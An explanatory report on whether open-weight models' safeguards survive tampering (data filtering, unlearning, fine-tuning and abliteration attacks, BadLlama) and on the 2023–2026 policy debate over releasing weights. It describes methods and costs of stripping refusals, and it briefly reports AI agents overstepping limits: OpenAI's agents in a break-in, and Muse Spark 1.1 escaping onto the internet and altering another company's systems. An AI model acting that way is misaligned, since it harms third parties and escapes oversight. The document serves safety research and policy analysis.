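Instead of removing knowledge from a model, a developer can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text related to biological threats and some without. The researchers came mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

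The training data went through a two-stage filter. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the restricted subject, and a simple program sent any training document with at least two of these terms to the second stage. There, a small language model trained on labelled examples decided whether the document belonged to the restricted subject or was ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and skipped the second stage, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

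The strongest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search flagged. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part, which used more specialised text. Using the second stage in the final part reduced the share removed to 4.96%, which means the researchers' classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents there as harmless.

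The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much lower on WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second, harder version of the test, which scored each possible answer separately so that the model could not compare them.

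The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the restricted subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. They ran this attack four times, twice with LoRA and twice by changing all the weights. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' scores, so they passed the check that RepNoise and TAR had failed.

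This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive serious fine-tuning, but the attack was still cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, which BadLlama's $200 budget would cover at any price up to almost $6 per processor-hour. The attack used 305 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

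O'Brien and colleagues thought that good training data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP team had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless material. From this, O'Brien's team estimated that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help to assemble suitable data. The estimate is a reasonable guess, since nobody has measured how good the data would need to be.

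The models also limit the result, because they were weaker than other open models of their size and the researchers had not trained them to follow instructions. The tests measured only knowledge. Some attacks on the models' activations were surprisingly effective on the ordinary multiple-choice test, though not on the harder version.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false information about the subject. This did not help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspected that even false text about biology taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better.

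### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it that appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when the summary was in the prompt. This weakness is realistic because many AI systems can now search the web for such information.

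Adding a second defence, circuit breaking, helped. It trains a small add-on that disrupts the model's activations when the model processes text on a restricted subject, including text in the prompt. Models with this add-on often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer. Circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working under fine-tuning, even on unrelated text, so each defence covered a weakness of the other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

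O'Brien and colleagues argued that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the right text can read it themselves. This is probably true of an expert, but a novice might still need the model to explain the text or combine several papers. A test whose answers are all in one summary cannot measure that kind of help.

### Why filtering suits facts better than skills

Filtering has worked much less well against general bad behaviour. Other researchers had trained models on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that some of them resisted certain jailbreaks less well than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues tested several of the filtered models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

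Their explanation distinguishes knowledge from propensities, the things a model tends to do. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them has little basis for working it out. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special information, so a model can learn to do it from a few examples. Filtering therefore does not protect refusals. A person could presumably still train a model built on filtered data to accept every request, as BadLlama did with Llama 2, but its answers on the filtered subject would be poor.

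Programming presents a different problem because harmful and harmless programs can share much of their code. A program that copies someone's files to another computer, for example, may be a backup tool or a way to steal them. To stop a model from learning to write programs that steal files, a developer would have to remove much of what teaches it to write backup tools. Lermen and colleagues had already objected that filtering does not deal with abilities that have both good and bad uses. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for the same reason.

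Subjects can also be too narrow to filter well. Casper and colleagues concluded from the available studies that removing whole areas of science or engineering gave lasting protection, but removing niche topics did not. A model may be able to reconstruct a missing niche topic from related material. Filtering seems to work best for a subject that is too broad to reconstruct this way and separate enough that a developer can do without it. Some of biology meets both conditions, although filtering it still removes material that honest biologists would want.

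### Results from 2026

Much of the recent work has returned to unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge in a finished model, because a developer can do this without training a new one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains one reason why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly. A common method, NPO, leaves the model at a point where small changes to the weights have large effects. A proposed remedy is to look for weights that still work after the worst small change δ:

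min over θ of [ max over small δ of L(θ + δ) ]

L is low when the model has lost the restricted knowledge and kept the rest. The inner maximum represents the attacker, as in TAR, but it covers any small change to the weights instead of a simulated fine-tuning run. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that a method of this kind gave inconsistent protection and often harmed the model's general performance. The paper's own method targets less prominent parts of the model's activations. In two model families, it reduced how much knowledge fine-tuning restored, as measured by the WMDP questions in biology and computer security, and preserved the general-knowledge score.

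*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a large improvement on a model with 7 billion weights. NPO alone reduced the model's score on the biology questions to 26%, and fine-tuning on just 60 examples brought it back to 63%. With the new defence added, the score after the same attack was 36%. The gain is real, but 60 examples is very few. O'Brien and colleagues used more than 24,000 documents, so the two results are not a fair basis for comparing the defences.

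*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filtered training data by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, which may spare more of the harmless text around them. It measured the effect by how much compute a model trained on filtered data would need to predict the unwanted material as well as an unfiltered model. By this measure, the filter became more effective as models grew. That is encouraging, because Casper and colleagues had been unsure whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need much more extensive filtering. The paper also raises the concern that a filtered model might be harder to control.

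*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested whether some defences against fine-tuning also stop two simpler attacks, abliteration and supplying the first words of an answer. The defences made models safer in ordinary use but left harmful knowledge in place, and these attacks could still bring it out. The same paper proposed training a model to resist abliteration, which made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is too narrow a standard, because someone running their own copy can change the prompt or the activations at much lower cost.

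### Released models

Anyone can download the models from the TAR and Deep Ignorance papers, but they are research models that few people would choose for ordinary work. The most important test of these methods on a widely used model was done on OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to Casper and colleagues, the OpenAI team that tested altered versions of gpt-oss (Wallace and colleagues) found one form of data filtering ineffective for that model.

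The failure on gpt-oss does not necessarily contradict Deep Ignorance. Casper and colleagues suggested that the result may depend on how a developer filters the data, but they could not compare the cases closely because companies often don't say how much data they removed. OpenAI had also assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, while each attack in Deep Ignorance used 34 processor-hours. Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the Deep Ignorance work and are the first two names on the later paper, so they had some interest in explaining the difference. Still, the failure on gpt-oss is a good reason not to assume that a result from a small research model will hold for a leading one.

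O'Brien and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material from training data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, describes built-in safeguards as promising but still at an early stage, which seems fair.

### What a convincing test needs

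A developer should first state what kind of attacker the safeguard is meant to stop. Qi and colleagues compared this with the rating of safes, where one common grade means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer making a similar claim for a model would specify the types of attack and the computing, data and expertise available to the attacker. Even a modest claim can be useful, because a safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning would still keep an honest company from removing refusals by accident.

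Within that budget, the attacks need to differ in kind as well as in settings. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set that includes openly harmful fine-tuning, harmless or disguised training data, LoRA, and direct changes to activations. Developers can build a defence that passes a fixed set, so Qi and colleagues asked for attacks designed against the particular defence, repeated several times, with the worst result reported as well as the average. The worst result matters most for an open-weight model, since one successful attacker can publish the altered version. Testers also have to stop training at some point, but *A Few Steps Further* argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, so a graph of recovered ability against the attacker's spending would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

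The test also needs a comparison with the cost of teaching the skill from scratch. Henderson and colleagues used a model with random weights, which made sense for a simple task like sorting biographies. It makes less sense for a large language model, because an attacker who started from random weights would have to teach it language as well. A better comparison is a model that has general abilities but never learned the restricted subject, and filtering produces roughly that. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this standard:

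R = (P_defence − P_unlearning) / (P_filtering − P_unlearning)

Each P is a model's performance after an attack. Suppose an ordinary unlearned model then scores 60%, a filtered model 30% and a model with the new defence 40%. R is (40 − 60) / (30 − 60), or about 0.67, so the defence provides about two-thirds of the extra protection that filtering would.

The defence in that paper trains a new model to imitate the outputs of an unlearned one, so knowledge hidden in the old model is presumably less likely to pass to the new one. Starting the new model from random weights gave strong protection but required a lot of computing. Starting from a partly scrambled copy of the old model required less computing but gave less protection. A developer can therefore choose how much computing to use, and R measures the protection gained.

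A safeguard can pass all of these tests and still make little difference if an equally capable model without it is available. To know how much this matters, developers would have to test their own models after removing the safeguards. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which appeared shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss, public documents gave no sign that the developers of open-weight models were doing this comprehensively.

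## How the results were used in the debate over releasing weights

The public debate about released weights began before the Palisade papers came out. In June 2023, after the first Llama leaked, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of releasing the model and what it had done to prevent abuse. The letter first raised concerns about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and three months later senators were hearing about biological weapons.

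### The Senate forum of September 2023

On 13 September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed meeting on AI with more than 20 technology executives and advocates. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to Fortune (2023). One guest was Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns about the social harms of technology. He criticised Llama 2 while Zuckerberg was in the room.

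Press accounts of the exchange are based on what attendees said. According to a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted, Harris said his team had removed Meta's safety controls from Llama 2 with $800 and a few hours of work, and that the model then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet.

Business Insider published a fuller account the following week, citing two senators and another person familiar with the meeting. It identified the weapon as anthrax and reported that Zuckerberg had said people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that these guides did not come up on YouTube, and that any that did would lack the detail and guidance Llama 2 offered.

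The two reports differ on what Harris's engineers had done. The Post reported that they removed the safety controls, while Business Insider reported that they took the model for a "test drive" and got the answer after some prompting. The second description would also fit a jailbreak of the ordinary model, and closed models could be jailbroken too. The Post's version is probably closer to what Harris meant, because a price and a number of hours make more sense for fine-tuning than for prompting.

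Neither report names the engineers, and neither does the Center for Humane Technology's podcast page introducing Harris's own account of the day, *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023). Palisade's researchers had been working on Llama 2 that summer, so they could have been involved, but these sources show no connection. Harris's figure of $800 is also at least four times what the BadLlama team reported. His team could have done its own fine-tuning or started from one of the uncensored versions already online. The forum therefore cannot count as a use of BadLlama, although Harris was making the same point about cost.

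One senator told Business Insider that the exchange stood out because nearly all the other speakers had said that Congress should protect innovation and require safeguards. The meeting moved on to the next speaker without further questions.

### Whether the instructions were right

Harris's example shows an added danger only if the instructions were both correct and hard to find, two conditions that are somewhat in tension. Neither news report mentions an expert checking that the instructions were correct, and Zuckerberg disputed that they were hard to find.

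Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had told a Senate hearing in July 2023 that AI tools of the time could fill in some of the missing steps in making biological weapons, though incompletely and unreliably. Anthropic's best model was stronger than Llama 2. If Llama 2 did give correct instructions for anthrax, the most likely reason is that they were common in the public web text it had learned from, which would support Zuckerberg. If they were rare in that text, Llama 2 probably got them wrong.

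A model might still help by combining scattered public information and sparing its user from having to judge which anonymous forum posts to trust. Harris's remark about guidance suggests that he had something like this in mind. But participants in the 2023 hackathon on pandemic viruses found that Llama 2 with its safety fine-tuning removed invented facts and references, so it would have been unreliable for assessing sources.

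Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told Filan that the altered models would answer any question but were "just not that smart", so they were not much help with many tasks. He agreed that researchers should compare a model with web search, and said that getting an answer in two seconds instead of five made basically no difference.

### The case against releasing the most capable models

Ladish thought the results mattered mainly for later models, because removable safeguards would not protect the public once a model could do real damage. The team had also used the results in a forum post to argue against releasing weights.

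The likely damage depends on who wants to cause it. In the interview with Filan, Ladish said that bioterrorism was rare mainly because few capable people want to kill many people. He thought that language models, perhaps combined with other tools, might increase the number of capable people tenfold. He found cybercrime easier to predict, because criminals already make money by locking people's files and demanding payment, and would use any tool that helped.

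Ladish was more concerned about future systems with general abilities close to a human's. If a developer trained such a system to behave safely and the training made it somewhat less powerful, a competitor who stole or downloaded the weights would have a reason to remove the training. Ladish called this a very specific story and doubted that fine-tuning would make such a system safe at all, but he complained that discussions of open weights usually left the subject out. He praised a recent Stanford paper on marginal risk, apparently the one by Kapoor and colleagues, but said that it had omitted the most important part.

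The experiments support only the first step of this argument, that people with the weights can remove the safeguards. The claim that future models will be dangerous enough for this to matter is a forecast. A critic can accept everything in the BadLlama paper and still reject the forecast, or think the benefits of release are worth the risk. But the argument is stronger than Harris's anecdote, because it does not depend on Llama 2 being dangerous.

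Two other positions came out of the Senate forum. Harris disputed Meta's right to make the decision, saying that it had "unilaterally decided for the whole world" what was safe. According to the Press Herald, Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters that publishing some models was fine but publishing some future ones might not be, and that developers would need to evaluate models as they went.

### The Commerce Department's inquiry

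On 30 October 2023, the day before the BadLlama paper appeared, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that named the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights. The warning applied to what the order called dual-use foundation models, meaning large general models that pose a serious security risk or could easily be modified to pose one. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. The order cites no research, so it is not possible to tell whether the fine-tuning papers published earlier that month influenced it.

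The order told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on models with widely available weights. The department gave the job to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. The NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300.

OpenAI's comment shows how a company could accept the fine-tuning results without opposing release. OpenAI argued that tests of an open-weight model should reflect the ways other people could modify it, including by fine-tuning. On this view, a developer should make the most dangerous version it reasonably can and measure what that version can do before deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI followed this procedure the next year with gpt-oss.

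In its July 2024 report, the NTIA accepted that people can remove a released model's safeguards and that the developer cannot take the weights back. But it assessed the marginal risk of open models by comparing them with closed models and other existing technology, much as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended, so it treated the removal of refusals as only one part of the question.

The NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. Restrictions would have immediately harmed researchers and small companies that relied on open models, and developers in other countries could have kept publishing them. The NTIA therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about risks, evaluate it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

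This decision was reasonable given the evidence available in 2024. Studies of biological uplift had found that models gave little or no advantage over the internet, and the fine-tuning papers had not measured uplift. But monitoring works less well for open weights than for most products, because a regulator that finds a dangerous fault in a published model cannot recall it like a car and can only stop the next release. For monitoring to be useful, regulators would have to predict what a model could do before its developer published it, for example from tests of earlier and stronger closed models.

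The policy soon lost its political basis. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in its AI plan of July 2025 his administration encouraged American companies to release open-weight models.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature tried a different approach in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which would have made the original developer responsible for some of what other people did with its model. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

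Under the bill, an altered copy of a model remained a "covered model derivative" of the original unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations at a cost of more than $10 million. Removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of that, so the resulting copy would have counted as a derivative, and the original developer's duty of care extended to derivatives. The developer also had to explain how its safety tests accounted for possible modifications after training.

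Two provisions limited this responsibility. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled, not those downloaded to someone else's computer. The bill also did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Under that exception, if the anthrax instructions had been easy to find on YouTube, as Zuckerberg told Harris, a developer would not have been responsible for a model that repeated them.

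Meta and other opponents argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models, because no developer can predict everything strangers will do with the weights. The fine-tuning results strengthened this objection by showing that a developer could not rely on a model's refusals to meet the duty of care. The results also helped the bill's supporters, who could answer that a company unable to protect a dangerous model should not publish it.

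Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a different reason. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, although smaller ones might be as dangerous. Llama 2 would have been far below the limit. A common estimate of training computation is six calculations per weight per token, which for the 70B model gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³

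or less than 1% of 10²⁶. In 2025 California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between a model's original developer and anyone who later modifies it. Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model has duties only for the modification. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

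By this measure, someone who removes a model's safety fine-tuning has no such duties. For Llama 2 13B, a third of the pre-training comes to 122,880 processor-hours. BadLlama's budget would have bought about 133 processor-hours, so the team could have repeated its work more than 900 times without reaching the threshold. The rule makes sense for the many companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents, which should not have to meet the obligations of a major AI developer. But because it is based on the amount of computing used, it also exempts people who remove refusals, which takes very little computing.

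Under the Act, protection against this kind of change therefore depends on the original developer. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then evaluate it and reduce the risks, even if the weights are public. Developers who follow the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act should use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and take into account how they release the model.

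No developer of a leading open-weight model has publicly demonstrated safeguards that meet a strict version of this standard. The best results so far come from small research models that had never learned the restricted subject, and the attacks used to test them were inexpensive. A developer might still comply by showing that its model is not capable enough to be dangerous even with the safeguards removed. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

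### Testing a model as if it were stripped

In *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1*, the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for AI safety laws, argued that developers who cannot make refusals permanent can at least test the model with the refusals removed. It gave Meta credit for testing whether Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, increased catastrophic risks. But as far as it could tell from Meta's technical report, the company had run these tests only on the version it had fine-tuned to be safe, and earlier research had shown that people could cheaply undo that fine-tuning.

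The criticism is stronger than the BadLlama team's criticism of Llama 2 because, by mid-2024, the fine-tuning results had been public for nine months and a developer could no longer overlook them by accident. Which version is tested matters less when the test questions look harmless, as many of OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, but a tester cannot know this without checking.

This approach uses the fine-tuning results more directly than the other positions do. It requires no forecast about future models and does not assume that open release is good or bad. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide what score is too high, and OpenAI kept its threshold for gpt-oss private.

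### How Meta's position changed

Meta never promised to publish every model. In his prepared statement for the Senate forum, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) told senators that the company was not "zealots" about openness and also considered closed models good. He argued that publishing models gave more people access to AI, let outsiders find and fix problems, and kept American companies in charge of technical standards. He noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also said Meta would reconsider if AI systems ever got close to superintelligence.

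He also listed Meta's safeguards and said that cloud companies would add filters to the versions that "most people will actually use". This fairly described how Meta protected ordinary customers, but it did not address Harris's example of a person who had removed the safeguards and would avoid the filters.

Zuckerberg made a stronger case for openness in July 2024, when he called open-source AI the path forward in an open letter published alongside Llama 3.1. He was more cautious a year later, when he wrote in a memo on "personal superintelligence" that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

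By 2026 Meta was deciding case by case whether to release a model's weights. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), it began selling access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, on 9 July but planned to publish the weights of the next version. This is consistent with the condition Zuckerberg had set in 2023, but it does not show that the fine-tuning results changed his mind, because a company that has spent heavily on a model also has commercial reasons to charge for access.

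### The demonstration to House members

On 22 April 2026, NCITE, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, held a closed briefing with the House Homeland Security Committee where House members could try stripped models. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), published by the committee, reprints a Politico report on it. The committee and Politico both used the word "jailbroken", although NCITE's materials distinguished ordinary models from abliterated ones.

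NCITE's researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave a step-by-step answer. At the briefing, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got a reply in under three seconds. Representative Gabe Evans said that the models had also answered questions about making a nuclear bomb. The organisers concealed the names of the models, which included American and foreign ones.

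This was better evidence than Harris had offered in 2023, because the members could type their own questions and the comparison showed that the refusals accounted for the difference. But the report mentions no check of the answers' accuracy and no comparison with what a web search would have found. The speed of the answers is little evidence of danger, since a language model can write a bad plan as fast as a good one.

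The committee's introduction went further and stated that extremists were "increasingly turning" to models without safeguards. NCITE may have unpublished evidence for this, but there is little public evidence. Tech Against Terrorism searched for such use later in the year and found one clear case. The Politico report mentioned a suspected gunman who had allegedly discussed an attack at Florida State University with ChatGPT, a closed model. Representative Andy Ogles's observation that most of the tools were easy to get was better supported.

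### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 the debate turned to China after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official said the US government had evidence that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 partly through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that did this, and technology firms began to fear a ban on open models.

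They answered on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). An early version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mainly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). A later version lists about 270 organisations, including GitHub, which hosts the most popular tool for stripping models, and Venice, which sells access to stripped models.

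Most of the letter is about economics. Open models let a hospital or a small business use advanced AI without training its own model or paying the highest prices for simple tasks. They increase competition, and customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. None of this conflicts with the fine-tuning results. A company can adapt an open model to its own work because it has the weights, and BadLlama's makers could remove Llama 2's refusals for the same reason.

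The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of a model once they publish it, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The 2023 papers had made the same point. The signatories concluded that governments should not prohibit open models and should base protections on harms that have occurred. They added that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

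Waiting for demonstrated harm is sensible when the early harms are small and a government has time to respond. It is much riskier when the first harm could be a disaster such as a pandemic. The NTIA had allowed for such cases by keeping restrictions possible if monitoring showed that risks were growing.

The letter also argues that openness may be one of the best ways to make AI secure, as it has been for software. Part of this claim is well supported. Access to weights let Arditi and colleagues study how models refuse, and it let other researchers test TAR and RepNoise. But the research on refusal also produced abliteration. Repairs are also less effective for open models than for software, because someone who runs a web server wants to install a security fix, while someone who wants a model to help with a crime will keep the old version.

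The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* took a similar position on grounds of liberty. It argued that the greater risk at present was that government restrictions would harm innovation and freedom, and that neither open nor closed technology was inherently better. This is partly a judgement about values, so experiments on model refusals cannot settle it.

### Anthropic's reply

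Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of trying to hold back Chinese competitors that threatened its business. On 27 July its chief executive responded in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), writing that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good.

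He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because a ban would miss the people he worried about. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights. His second fear was that someone would use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, he thought open models somewhat riskier in this respect because they are harder to monitor and nobody can recall them. But attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses, so the ban would do little to stop them.

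Amodei instead proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Testing before release matters most for open models, because developers can't take back the weights once they publish them. The tests would also have to include a version of the model with its safety fine-tuning removed, because a user can remove it in minutes.

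Amodei and the signatories disagreed most clearly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's example was cybersecurity, where defenders can use a strong model to find weaknesses in their own systems before an attacker does. Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents gave this some support, because closed models had refused to help and an open one had not. Amodei's example was biology. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reported that he feared capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons, while preparing a defence would take years even in the best case.

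Both could be right about their own example. Software companies can distribute a fix within hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials and then reach billions of people. If so, a policy that treats all open models alike would be too strict for one field or too lax for the other. The biological argument still depends on a forecast, because the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found at most a modest benefit for novices.

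Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the processors on which people run open models, and Anthropic loses customers when a cheap open model is good enough. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quoted Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thought that many of the closed companies' safety concerns were genuine but that commercial motives mattered too. The article cited a Mozilla estimate from September that open models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A gap that small threatens the closed companies' business and gives defenders less time to prepare before anyone can download a model of similar ability and remove its safety fine-tuning.

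### Whether federal review should cover open models

In August 2026 the Trump administration completed a framework for testing powerful models before release. Companies would submit only closed American models that were among the best at hacking, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Open-weight models from American companies were exempt. Participation was voluntary, though executives thought refusing would be risky.

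Exempting open models from pre-release testing is hard to justify on safety grounds. An open model is harder to control after release than a closed one that is equally good at hacking, so testing it beforehand matters more. The usual reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because bad actors will remove them. People who make this reply are using the fine-tuning results to argue against oversight, which is the opposite of what the BadLlama team intended.

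MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, rejected this reply on 13 August. He argued that people can also remove the safety features of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to omit those features. He also pointed to accidents that involve no attacker. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake had let Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, and it had altered another company's systems. Publishing the weights of the next version would not make it less likely to do the same.

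The argument about accidents is the stronger of the two. Most people who download a model leave its safety training alone, so a test of the original version is useful to them. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because a provider can shut down a customer's fine-tuned version, while Meta cannot shut down a copy of Llama whose safety training has been removed. The objection also no longer applies if the reviewers test what the model can do without its refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because an attacker who removes the refusals still cannot easily add knowledge that the model lacks.

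MacCarthy also cited a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who had asked a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards how to make a dangerous virus and received an answer. MacCarthy did not report whether the answer was correct, an omission shared by Harris's anthrax example three years earlier.

MacCarthy wrote that review would have no force unless the government banned models that failed. Critics answer that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies, because published weights spread around the world within minutes. He replied that most people get models from a few sites such as Hugging Face or run them through large cloud companies, and that a US ban could reach all of these. The models would still exist, but ordinary users would find them less attractive and harder to get. He proposed cooperation with China to address countries outside American jurisdiction.

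A ban of this kind would probably reduce casual misuse but do less against a determined group, which needs only one copy. Khawam (2026) reached a similarly limited conclusion about trade law in September, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can still help only if governments apply them at the right points.

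### Proposals since October 2026

Some later proposals support open models but call for a test before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American AI companies the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models regularly, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

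The institute wants more open models because developers increasingly start with Chinese ones, which independent tests have found much easier to jailbreak than American models. That difference matters to a business whose customers might try to manipulate its chatbot, but it matters little to someone who intends to remove the model's refusals, since this is easy with both kinds. The institute acknowledges that its models would have to be strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish, and describes the range that would meet both requirements as narrow. Evaluators would overestimate that range if they tested only the version with refusals.

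Congress had not settled the matter by the end of the year. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. The reported changes would let states keep stricter laws, expand the reporting of safety incidents, and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. The Leadership Now Project, a business group, also wanted the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that posed a catastrophic risk. Officials could use that power on a closed model at any time, but on an open one only before the developer published the weights.
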